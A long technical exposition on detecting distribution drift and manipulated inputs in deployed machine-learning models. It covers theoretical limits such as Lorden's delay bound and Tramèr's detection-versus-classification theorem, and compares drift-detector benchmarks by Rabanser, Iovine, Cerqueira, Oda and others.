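A detector without labels computes its score from the inputs alone. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, the distribution of the scores also stays the same, and the detector raises alarms as often as before. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate therefore detects such a change 1% of the time, however much data it uses.

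If the inputs also change, for example because a recession lowers incomes, a detector could notice that but could not tell whether P(y|x) had changed. The operator needs labels to determine that, though not necessarily many. If the lender knows last year's rate, the repayment records of about 110 renters would be enough to detect the change in the table 80% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

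Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that detectors based on a model's accuracy can miss drift even with labels. In the example, a model that predicts "repaid" for everyone is wrong 15% of the time in both years.

### Delay and false alarms

For a detector that runs continuously, the main limit comes from Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on detecting changes grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1971 he proved that if a detector averages γ inputs between false alarms, its detection delay is at least about

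ln(γ) / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average of ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) over new inputs. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over all possible change times and all possible inputs before the change. Lai later derived a similar bound for a less strict measure that averages over those earlier inputs (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

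*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition that a detector allowed only one false alarm in γ inputs has to collect about ln(γ) units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each input after the change adds D units on average. Similarly, the gambler in the e-process example has to raise the logarithm of the capital by ln(γ) to multiply the capital by γ, and each new input raises the logarithm by D on average.

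Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms, operators can make false alarms rarer while adding fairly little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states the corresponding result for CUSUM, whose mean time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while its delay grows only in proportion to it. This is why the higher threshold in the earlier CUSUM example made false alarms about 21 times rarer but only doubled the delay.

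If a feature is normally distributed and its mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. A shift half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect. The table applies the formula, with 10,000 inputs between false alarms, to two such shifts and to the earlier label-shift example, where the default rate doubled. The last column gives the approximate delay of the best possible CUSUM.

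| Signal | Change | D per input | ln(10,000) / D | Delay of the best CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed feature | Mean rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 74 | 50 |
| Normally distributed feature | Mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 1,840 | 600 |
| Short credit history | 22% to 24% | 0.0011 | 8,070 | 1,550 |
| Model predicts default | 16% to 22% | 0.0123 | 750 | 310 |
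| Actual default | 10% to 20% | 0.0444 | 207 | 110 |

The CUSUM delays are shorter than the supposed minimum because Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of extremely rare false alarms. At 10,000 inputs, it overstates the shortest possible delay by a factor of three for the shift of 0.1 and by even more for credit histories. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports that Moustakides later proved CUSUM to be exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, so the last column is a better guide to the shortest possible delay. This optimal version of CUSUM adds up ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) for each input instead of counting errors.

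Small shifts take hundreds of inputs to detect in either column of the table. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate this with a simulated series whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations. The change is not visible in their plot, and the detector needed about 500 inputs to find it. They used a different rule, which raises an alarm when the estimated probability of a change reaches 80%, so their result is not directly comparable with those in the table.

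The last three rows describe the same drift, and a lender that monitors credit histories needs about 14 times as many cases to detect it as one that monitors defaults. But the delays are measured in inputs, not days, and 1,550 applications may arrive in a week, while the 110 defaults and repayments may take a year. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates a much larger D, about 3.5, for a set of 33 measurements that are taken at each token of a language model's output and change when the model starts to make things up. For that D and 10,000 tokens between false alarms, the formula gives a minimum delay of about three tokens.

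Some operators would rather limit the chance of any false alarm during a fixed period, such as a year. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a similar bound for this case, where the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

These calculations assume independent inputs, a single sudden change and known distributions before and after it. An operator rarely knows the new distribution in advance, so the delay will probably be longer.

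### Rare manipulation in a large batch

Suppose someone alters a share q of all inputs. For any property of an input, such as an income above 50,000, let P be the share of clean inputs with that property and Q the share of altered inputs with it. Among all inputs, the share is then (1 − q)P + qQ, which differs from P by q(Q − P). Since P and Q lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at most q in size. The largest difference over all properties is called the total variation distance, which Hinder and colleagues use in their proofs.

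If q is 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten altered inputs. The table compares the most these inputs can add to a count with how much that count ordinarily varies between clean batches.

| Clean inputs with the property | Expected number in a clean batch | Standard deviation | Most that ten altered inputs can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
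| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 |

For common properties, the manipulation's effect is too small to distinguish from random variation. A larger batch reduces that variation relative to the effect, but slowly. In the first row, the altered inputs would stand out by three standard deviations only in a batch of nine million, after 9,000 of them had already reached the model. By then, ordinary drift would probably have moved the share by more than the manipulation did.

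The last row is an exception. If one clean application in 100,000 contains a certain employer code, a clean batch of 10,000 would contain three or more such applications only about once in 6,500 batches. Ten such applications would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed. But the operator has to know which code to monitor. With 10,000 equally rare codes, at least one code would appear three or more times in about 79% of clean batches.

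A detector could also combine many properties, each of which is only slightly more common among altered inputs. There is a limit to how much this can help. Suppose no kind of input is more than R times as common among altered inputs as among clean ones. For any test on a batch of n independent inputs, a standard inequality then gives

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ ½ × √((1 + q²(R − 1))ⁿ − 1)

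If R is 10, the right-hand side is 0.15 for the batch above. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would therefore detect the manipulation at most about 20% of the time, whichever score it used.

A batch test can miss manipulation that affects only a small share of the inputs, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nobody is manipulating the model. Detectors that score each input separately avoid this problem, and grouping the data differently can too. For example, if ten of 10,000 loan applications are altered and all ten come from a broker who submitted 20, the altered share is 0.1% of the whole batch but 50% of that broker's applications.

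### Tests on many features

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that MMD and similar tests can miss a difference when the data have many features, even though the error in estimating MMD² from n inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whatever the number of features. The true MMD² may become so small that even an accurate estimate cannot distinguish it from zero. Researchers once widely believed that the tests work well however many features the data have, partly because of the result about estimation error.

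They also argued that earlier experiments had often made the task easier as the number of features grew. If the mean of every feature shifts by one standard deviation, 100 features contain far more evidence than one. To make the comparison fair, they kept the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as they added features. In one example, only the first feature shifts, by one standard deviation, and the rest are noise. With σ chosen by the usual median rule, MMD² is approximately 0.03 for 10 features and 0.0004 for 1,000. If σ is too small, MMD² shrinks exponentially as features are added. In their simulations, the detection rate fell as the number of features grew, for every σ they tried.

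The 2014 paper derived the decline in MMD² but demonstrated the loss of power mainly by simulation, and its conclusion says that the question remained open. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, then proved a formula for the power of the tests when only the means differ. For d independent features with equal variance and a small shift, it is

detection rate ≈ Φ(−z + nΨ² / √(8d))

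Here n is the number of inputs in each of the two samples, and Ψ is the total length of the shift in standard deviations. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%. To keep the detection rate constant, n must grow with the square root of the number of features d, so 100 times as many features require ten times as many inputs. The same formula holds for the energy distance, a test based on the distances between inputs. The proof requires a larger σ than the median rule gives, but the median rule worked about as well in the paper's experiments.

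Ramdas and colleagues also proved that no test can do better under these conditions if the shift may point in any direction. The loss therefore comes from looking for every possible shift at once, not from using kernels. If the shift affects only one feature, an operator can do better by testing each feature separately. The table shows roughly how many inputs each sample needs for an 80% detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate when one feature shifts by 0.5 standard deviations. The kernel figures come from a fuller version of the formula, and the separate tests use the Bonferroni correction.

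| Number of features | Kernel test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 63 |
| 50 | 230 | 137 |
| 3,072 | 1,590 | 212 |

The advantage reverses if the same total shift is spread evenly over all 50 features, moving each by 0.07 standard deviations. The kernel test still needs about 230 inputs per sample, while the separate tests need about 820. An operator who cannot predict which kind of drift will occur has a good reason to run both, with a stricter threshold for each.

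For images, detection is probably easier than the number of pixels would suggest. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) shows that if the data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the power of a kernel test depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. Many manipulation detectors also make this manifold assumption. How much the result helps depends on the surface's dimension, which an operator usually doesn't know.

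No test can guarantee a given detection rate for every drift at a fixed sample size because, as Ramdas and colleagues note, two distributions can differ and still be arbitrarily similar. A detector's sample-size requirement is therefore meaningful only for a specified size and kind of drift.

### Drift that fits the window

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as last week and this week. Hinder and colleagues prove that common versions of this method miss some drifts completely, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference. These detectors compare only the average distribution in each window, so they cannot detect a drift in which the two averages always agree.

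Regular seasonal change can escape detection without anyone intending it. Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants are under 25 on weekdays and 34% at weekends. Any seven consecutive days contain five weekdays and two weekend days, so the average is always 24%. A detector that compares one week with the next never raises an alarm, although the input distribution changes twice a week. The same detector with one-day windows would react to every weekend.

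Which drifts stay hidden depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

| Reference window | Drift that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Slides along directly before the current window, with the same length | Any pattern that repeats with the length of the window |
| Stays fixed | A pattern that repeats with the length of the current window and has the same average as the reference |
| Starts with an initial period and keeps growing | Variation within the initial period, if the data then stay at its average |

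The table applies to detectors that update after every input. A detector that processes data in separate blocks can miss any variation within a block as long as the block averages match.

Conversely, if only constant streams satisfy the condition for staying hidden, the detector finds every drift, given unlimited data and a proper distance measure. Combining windows of different lengths leaves fewer drifts hidden, because a drift must go undetected at every length. With sliding windows of seven and ten days, only patterns that repeat every day would stay hidden. Detectors that look for any change within a single window don't have this blind spot.

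Hinder and colleagues tested the theory with an MMD permutation test on artificial streams of 1,000 inputs, repeating each setting 500 times. On a periodic stream that matched the sliding windows, the lowest p-value in the stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in about 80% of runs, so the detector would have raised no alarm in those runs at any usual significance level. Using a fixed reference of 150 inputs on the same stream gave p-values close to zero. Only one combination of stream and window did not match the theory's predictions.

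A drift can stay hidden from a detector if its pattern closely fits the detector's window. Such drifts may be numerically unstable, since a slight mismatch can expose them. Seasonal changes are likely to fit closely, however, because operators tend to choose windows of a day, a week or a year, and customers' behavior repeats over the same periods.

This can be an advantage, because an operator who wants to ignore a regular cycle can match the window to it. On measurements with a weekly rhythm, Hinder and colleagues found that one-day windows picked out the weekends, while one-week windows mainly picked out a real fault. The risk is that the detector will miss a model that works badly during part of the cycle. If the lender's model is inaccurate for young applicants, it makes more mistakes every weekend, and a detector with one-week windows would never reveal this.

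### Detecting and classifying altered inputs

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a model with a detector that withstands all changes to an image up to size e can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to size e/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. The gap in difficulty between rejecting an altered image and classifying it correctly is therefore smaller than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the image originally showed.

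The size of a change can be any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A system "withstands" changes to a clean image if it accepts and correctly classifies that image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance e. Requiring the system to accept the clean image rules out a detector that rejects everything.

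The new classifier receives an image that someone may have changed by up to e/2, and works as follows:

1. It runs the original system. If the system accepts the image, the classifier returns its answer.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. It returns the system's answer for the image it found.

Suppose the original photograph shows a cat. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original lies within e/2 of the altered image and the system accepts the original. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within e/2 of the altered one, and therefore within e of the original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer is always "cat".

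Tramèr compares this result with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical, because the number of possible images is enormous and there is no reliable way to shorten the search for neural networks. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of size e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to changes of size e.

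Researchers can use the theorem to compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results for one detector that amount to at least 75% accuracy on small colour photographs, counting rejected attacks as correct answers. This was for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 2.9, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 5% of its range. If the claim holds for all attacks, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% accuracy for changes up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of, from 2021, reached 30%.

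He examined 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than the best one known. Three of the detectors described earlier are among the 12. All sizes in the table are Euclidean distances.

| Detector | Images | Size e | Claimed accuracy with detection, up to e | Best known classifier, up to e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
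| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Small colour photographs | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | Larger photographs | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | Small colour photographs | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |

Tramèr calculated most of the claimed accuracies himself, by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. This counts some failures twice, so the original claims may imply higher accuracies than his figures.

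These comparisons cast doubt on the claims but don't refute them, because nobody has proved that a slow classifier can't be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks it unlikely, because current methods seem to lack data rather than computing power. On the small colour photographs, they can already resist attacks on all of their training images and fail only on new ones. The classifier in his proof needs no more training data than the detector, so if a claim were valid, the detector's designers would have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. That is harder to believe because many of the detectors use simple statistical tests.

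A more ordinary explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr treats their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack. A paper that claimed only to detect the attacks it tested could be correct, and the theorem would not apply to it. Later attacks designed with knowledge of the detectors defeated many of them. Tramèr's comparison also relies on the classifiers available at the time, and a more robust classifier would narrow the gaps.

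Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that their detector for handwritten digits missed at most 5% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of up to 20%, for changes up to a distance of 8.9. This claim fails even without the theorem because, as Tramèr points out, that distance is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could replace a 7 with a genuine 1, which a detector should accept. Raghuram and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade their detector, but those attacks must have been far from the strongest possible.

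For a few systems, a mathematical proof guarantees the accuracy against every attack up to a given size, so the figure does not depend on how well the system was tested. These guarantees closely match the theorem's factor of two. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and one detector has 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr cautions that this comparison is less meaningful, because slow methods could well provide better guarantees.

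An operator can use the theorem to check a vendor's claim by comparing it with the best known classifier for changes half as large. The check doesn't apply to detectors that examine a series of queries, because the proof concerns decisions about single inputs. It is also hard to apply to prompt injection. A distance between texts is easy to define, but an attacker who can write a whole email has no reason to stay within a set distance of an existing text. Tramèr mentions a similar difficulty with adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign, because the usual measure of their size does not obey the triangle inequality.

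## Controlled experiments on drift

Because proofs describe idealized data, researchers test detectors on particular datasets by changing part of the data in a known way and recording whether and when each detector raises an alarm. For example, a researcher might shuffle 50,000 loan applications, change the labels of some applicants from the 30,001st onwards, and run a detector on the whole series. An alarm at application 12,000 would be false, while an alarm at application 30,400 would count as a detection with a delay of about 400 applications.

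In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows what changed and when, which the operator of a deployed model rarely does. The researcher can also repeat the test with larger or smaller changes. But the researcher chooses the drifts, so the average detection rate depends as much on that choice as on the detector. Shuffling the data removes seasonal and other patterns that cause false alarms in practice. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on how often the researcher adds drift.

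### Batches of images

Rabanser and colleagues made the comparison that most later studies build on. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They added noise to the test images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, removed images of one class, or turned images into adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method. Most changes came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. Each detector compared 10 to 10,000 test images with unchanged ones at a 5% significance level. The table shows the share of drifts each detector found, averaged over all changes and five random splits of the data.

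| Detector | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on the model's predicted classes | 3% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 28% | 51% | 67% |
| KS on each pixel value | 3% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on all pixel values | 14% | 22% | 32% | 55% | not tested |
| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 40% | 45% | 61% | not tested |

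The soft version of black-box shift detection, in the first row, did best overall. This surprised the researchers, because most of the changes were not label shifts, which the method was designed to detect. One advantage is that it needs only ten tests, one per class, while testing every colour value of a photograph takes 3,072 tests and a much stricter Bonferroni correction. Its lead was largest for medium-sized batches. With 10,000 images, KS tests on the output of an untrained autoencoder, which compresses images with random weights, found 77% of drifts, almost as many as the soft version.

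Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of change. The best detector found strong noise in 53% of cases with 50 images and in every case with 10,000, but it found the faintest noise in only 10% of cases even with 10,000. It also had trouble with missing classes, although that is a label shift. It found 7% of these cases in batches of 200 images, 33% in batches of 500 and 70% in batches of 10,000.

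The KS distance can explain these figures. If one of ten equally common classes disappears, the distribution of the model's probabilities for that class shifts by a KS distance of about 0.10. With ten tests and a reference of 10,000 images, the corrected threshold is about 0.12 for 200 new images, 0.08 for 500 and 0.02 for 10,000. The detector should miss the loss of a whole class in 200 images but find it in 500. Losing half of the class gives a distance of about 0.05, which is detectable only with 10,000 images, and losing a tenth gives 0.01, which is too small to detect at any of the three sizes. Since the three cases were equally common, the detection rate should be zero at 200 images, a third at 500 and two-thirds at 10,000, close to the measured rates.

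The detector flagged 40% of the batches with adversarial examples when each batch had 50 images, and 90% when each had 10,000. At least a tenth of the images in those batches were adversarial, so the result doesn't contradict the limits on detecting one altered input in a thousand.

Even data that researchers assume to be free of drift can contain some. The tests flagged drift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, although the split should be random. Many of the images that Rabanser and colleagues' domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. The drift was real but did not harm the model.

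Later tests ranked the methods differently. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) tested three natural drifts and found no clear winner among the older methods. With 50 heart patients from a different source, a domain classifier detected the drift in 98% of tests and black-box shift detection in 46%. The domain classifier used decision trees on a small table of medical features, which probably takes fewer examples to learn than images do. Singh found yet another ranking on tabular data, where KS detected up to 90% of drift days and MMD with its default kernel detected almost none.

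Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work. *Text-ADBench* (2025) tests whether detectors can pick out single unusual texts from their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent them. A drift detector also has to notice when ordinary texts become more or less common, so good results on that benchmark would not show that embeddings are good for detecting drift.

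### Streams of labelled data

Studies of error-based detectors usually feed labelled inputs one by one to a model that keeps learning. Iovine and colleagues showed how much the choice of model can matter. They ran three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drift and rated them with a common summary score:

score = (mean time between false alarms / mean detection delay) × share of drifts detected

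They repeated this with three models: naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class; a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces branches that have become inaccurate.

| Model | Detector | Inputs between false alarms | Delay in inputs | Drifts missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% | 10.4 |
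| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% | 14.2 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% | 8.8 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% | 40.4 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% | 7.2 |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% | 22.9 |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% | 14.4 |

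DDM ranked first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. With the tree, it found more drifts and found them sooner, but its false alarms were 169 times as frequent. The score has no upper limit, so very rare false alarms can outweigh many missed drifts. The score is also undefined for detectors that raise fewer than two false alarms, which excludes the best ones. The example comes from a single stream, and its scores and rounded percentages are consistent with a total of nine drifts. If so, DDM's score of 29.6 is based on three detections.

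To keep the model from influencing the comparison, Iovine and colleagues used one simple model throughout. It divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent class in the relevant cell. They tested ten detectors on 16 real and artificial datasets with nine settings of this model, and replaced the old score with one between 0 and 1:

score = detection rate × share of alarms that are true × (1 − mean delay / longest delay allowed)

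Suppose the longest delay allowed is 1,000 inputs. A detector that finds six of eight drifts after 300 inputs on average, with two false alarms, scores 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.39. One that finds all eight after 100 inputs, with eight false alarms, scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An operator who retrains a model after every alarm might well prefer the first detector because it raises fewer false alarms.

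Detectors generally scored worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. All ten detectors ran with their default settings, which Iovine and colleagues acknowledge probably put some at a disadvantage.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tuned the settings instead. They chose each detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, so that no detector could profit from settings made for the test data. Most detectors improved. The study covered 14 of them on seven real datasets, which the researchers shuffled to remove existing drift. In each of 50 trials per dataset and type of drift, they made one of four changes from a random point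 on:

- drop inputs in which a chosen feature is above its median
- put the features in a different order, so that income might appear in the column for age
- drop some of the inputs from one class, which causes label shift
- give one class the label of another, which causes concept drift without changing the inputs

The table shows results for sudden changes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are true, and a perfect detector scores 1. SEED and STEPD, which did best overall, both compare recent errors with earlier ones. ABCD(X) monitors only the features.

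| Detector | Filtered feature | Reordered features | Rarer class | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores are low. A program that raised an alarm after every input would score about 0.10, because it would catch every drift and about 5% of its alarms would happen to fall in the period that counts as correct. Several well-known detectors scored no higher than that on some changes. SEED itself found only 29% of the drifts from a filtered feature and 36% of those from a rarer class.

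ABCD(X) could not detect changed labels, because no detector can find that drift from the inputs alone. Cerqueira and colleagues give the same reason for its failure on the rarer class, but in that case the mix of inputs does change, so a more sensitive detector could have detected the drift. ABCD(X)'s low score for filtered features fits the theory that a change in one feature is hard to find among many.

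When features were reordered, CUSUM detected 2% of the drifts, DDM 4% and SEED 93%, although all three monitored the same model's errors. A large rise in errors should have triggered all of them. Perhaps the errors fell instead, or the set-up had a fault. Cerqueira and colleagues don't explain the difference.

In both 2026 benchmarks, gradual drift was harder to detect, but the results for Page–Hinkley differed: its scores were competitive in one and among the worst in the other. The benchmarks also differ on how much the model affects the results. Cerqueira and colleagues tested five models on one dataset with changed labels and concluded that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. That holds for SEED and STEPD, which were always among the better detectors. But Page–Hinkley scored between 0 and 0.06 with four of the models and 0.78 with the fifth, where it tied for second place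 among 12 detectors. HDDM-W, a detector that gives recent errors more weight, came first with one model and eighth with another. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a published ranking without testing the detectors on their own model.

### Repeated and late alarms

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count alarms. Suppose a sudden drift starts at input 10,000, an alarm counts as correct for the next 1,000 inputs, and a detector raises alarms at inputs 4,000, 10,200, 10,500, 10,900 and 11,400. The alarm at 10,200 is correct and the one at 4,000 is false, but researchers differ on how to count the other three.

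| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything after the first detection | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Count everything after the first detection as false | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Ignore repeated alarms only within the 1,000 inputs (Iovine and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Count every alarm within the 1,000 inputs as true (Cerqueira and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | 40% |

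Iovine and colleagues argue that repeated alarms usually refer to the same loss of accuracy, so counting them as false unfairly penalizes a detector. This is reasonable if someone is already investigating the first alarm. But if each alarm starts an automatic retraining, repeats are as wasteful as false alarms. The rule that counts them all as true seems the hardest to defend, because a detector can raise its share of true alarms by repeating alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues also report a detection rate that counts each drift only once, so repeated alarms don't distort the measure of missed drifts, but they still distort the F1 score.

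Studies also disagree about how to score late alarms when drift is gradual. Iovine and colleagues count the allowed delay from the start of the drift, while Cerqueira and colleagues count it from the end of the transition. If the transition and the allowed delay are both 2,500 inputs long, an alarm 4,000 inputs after the start is correct under Cerqueira's rule, but under Iovine's it is a false alarm and the drift also counts as missed. Iovine's rule seems too harsh here, since the data have changed and the operator would want to know.

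The more generous rule also makes alarms at random times more likely to count as correct. In the experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues, it doubles the period in which an alarm counts as correct, to about 11% of the stream on average. GMA, a detector that monitors a moving average of the errors, found every gradual drift, but only 7% to 8% of its alarms were true, and random alarms would have done at least as well. Most detectors scored lower on gradual drift despite having twice as long to react, which makes those lower scores more convincing.

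### Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates

A detector may find more drifts only because its detection threshold is lower. Oda therefore adjusted each detector until it raised no false alarms on artificial streams without drift, then tested it on other streams. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, with any change in the middle, and there were ten random versions of each kind of stream. Two kinds had concept drift. In SEA streams, the threshold that separates the classes moves, and in STAGGER streams, one classification rule replaces another. A third kind had only input drift.

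DDM and its variant EDDM, which monitors the distance between errors, raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley needed such a high threshold that it missed every SEA drift, and ADWIN missed 60% of them.

DDM's formula suggests one reason why adjusting the detector may not help. If a model makes no errors in its first 30 results, DDM stores zero as both the best error rate and its standard deviation. The alarm level is then zero no matter how many standard deviations the operator allows, so the next error triggers an alarm. A model with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no errors in its first 30 results, compared with 4% for a model with a 10% error rate. This might also help explain why DDM's results differ so much between models.

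Oda's own detector raised no false alarms in 40 runs and detected all 30 drifts, with delays of 500 to 1,650 inputs. It trains two classifiers to distinguish old from new data, one on the inputs alone and one on the inputs with their labels. If the labels make old and new data easier to tell apart, P(y|x) has changed. If only the inputs differ, the detector reports input drift. If old and new inputs barely overlap, it reports that it cannot compare them.

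These results need independent confirmation, because Oda is the only author, chose the streams and proposed one of the detectors being compared. A detector that raised no false alarms in 40 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 9% per run. Requiring no false alarms is also an unusual standard. An operator who can accept one a month may get much better results from ADWIN or Page–Hinkley than they gave in this comparison.

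Oda also tested delayed labels, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues assumed that labels arrive immediately. Delaying the labels by 1,000 inputs delayed the detection of concept drift by the same amount, from 1,300 to 2,300 inputs. It did not affect the detection of input drift, which needs no labels.

### Whether the drift does harm

Retraining after every correct alarm can be wasteful. In Oda's streams, retraining raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 86% after one kind of concept drift, but after input drift it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects to single-feature tests for the same reason.

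After an alarm, an operator can check for harm with a few labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new inputs that a domain classifier ranks as most unusual and counting the model's mistakes on them. They found that this required labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 inputs. But the labelled inputs are not typical of the batch, so the model's error rate on them can overstate the harm. If a tenth of the inputs have changed and the model is wrong about half of those, its overall accuracy falls by at most five percentage points, even though it gets about half of the labelled inputs wrong.

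*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that monitors harm directly by tracking the model's error rate. The method uses labelled examples to compute an upper limit for the normal error rate, then updates a lower limit for the error rate in use as new labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. For example, if the normal error rate is 10%, its upper limit is 12.5% and the tolerance is five points, the method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 17.5%. As with an e-process, the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level however often the operator checks.

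They tested the method on handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved or covered with zigzag lines, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although a person would probably consider it the least harmful change. In a test on photographs with artificial fog, the model gave a set of possible classes that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered this rate by more than the tolerance of five points. An ordinary drift detector could correctly have flagged the milder changes too.

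When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so, like DDM, it reacts slowly after a long stable period. If a model has made 10% errors in 10,000 results and then makes 30%, the average takes another 6,000 results to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test at every input avoids this delay, but the guarantee is then on the mean time between false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the guaranteed mean is only 20 inputs. To guarantee 10,000 inputs, that chance must be 0.01%, so each test needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

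Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with a second model that predicts where the first will make large errors. These predictions were poor, so they used them only to sort inputs into high and low risk, and monitored the share of high-risk inputs. On thousands of artificial drifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of the harmful drifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

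The artificial drifts suited the method. The researchers removed most examples of a group from the first model's training data and later brought that group back. The second model apparently learned from data that still included the group, so it could learn that the first model was bad at it. In a harder test, they trained models on census data from one US state and applied them to other states and later years. The detection rate fell to 48%, though only 2% of alarms were false. The guarantee against false alarms also requires that low-error inputs the second model rates as risky don't become more common. Like every method without labels, this one misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

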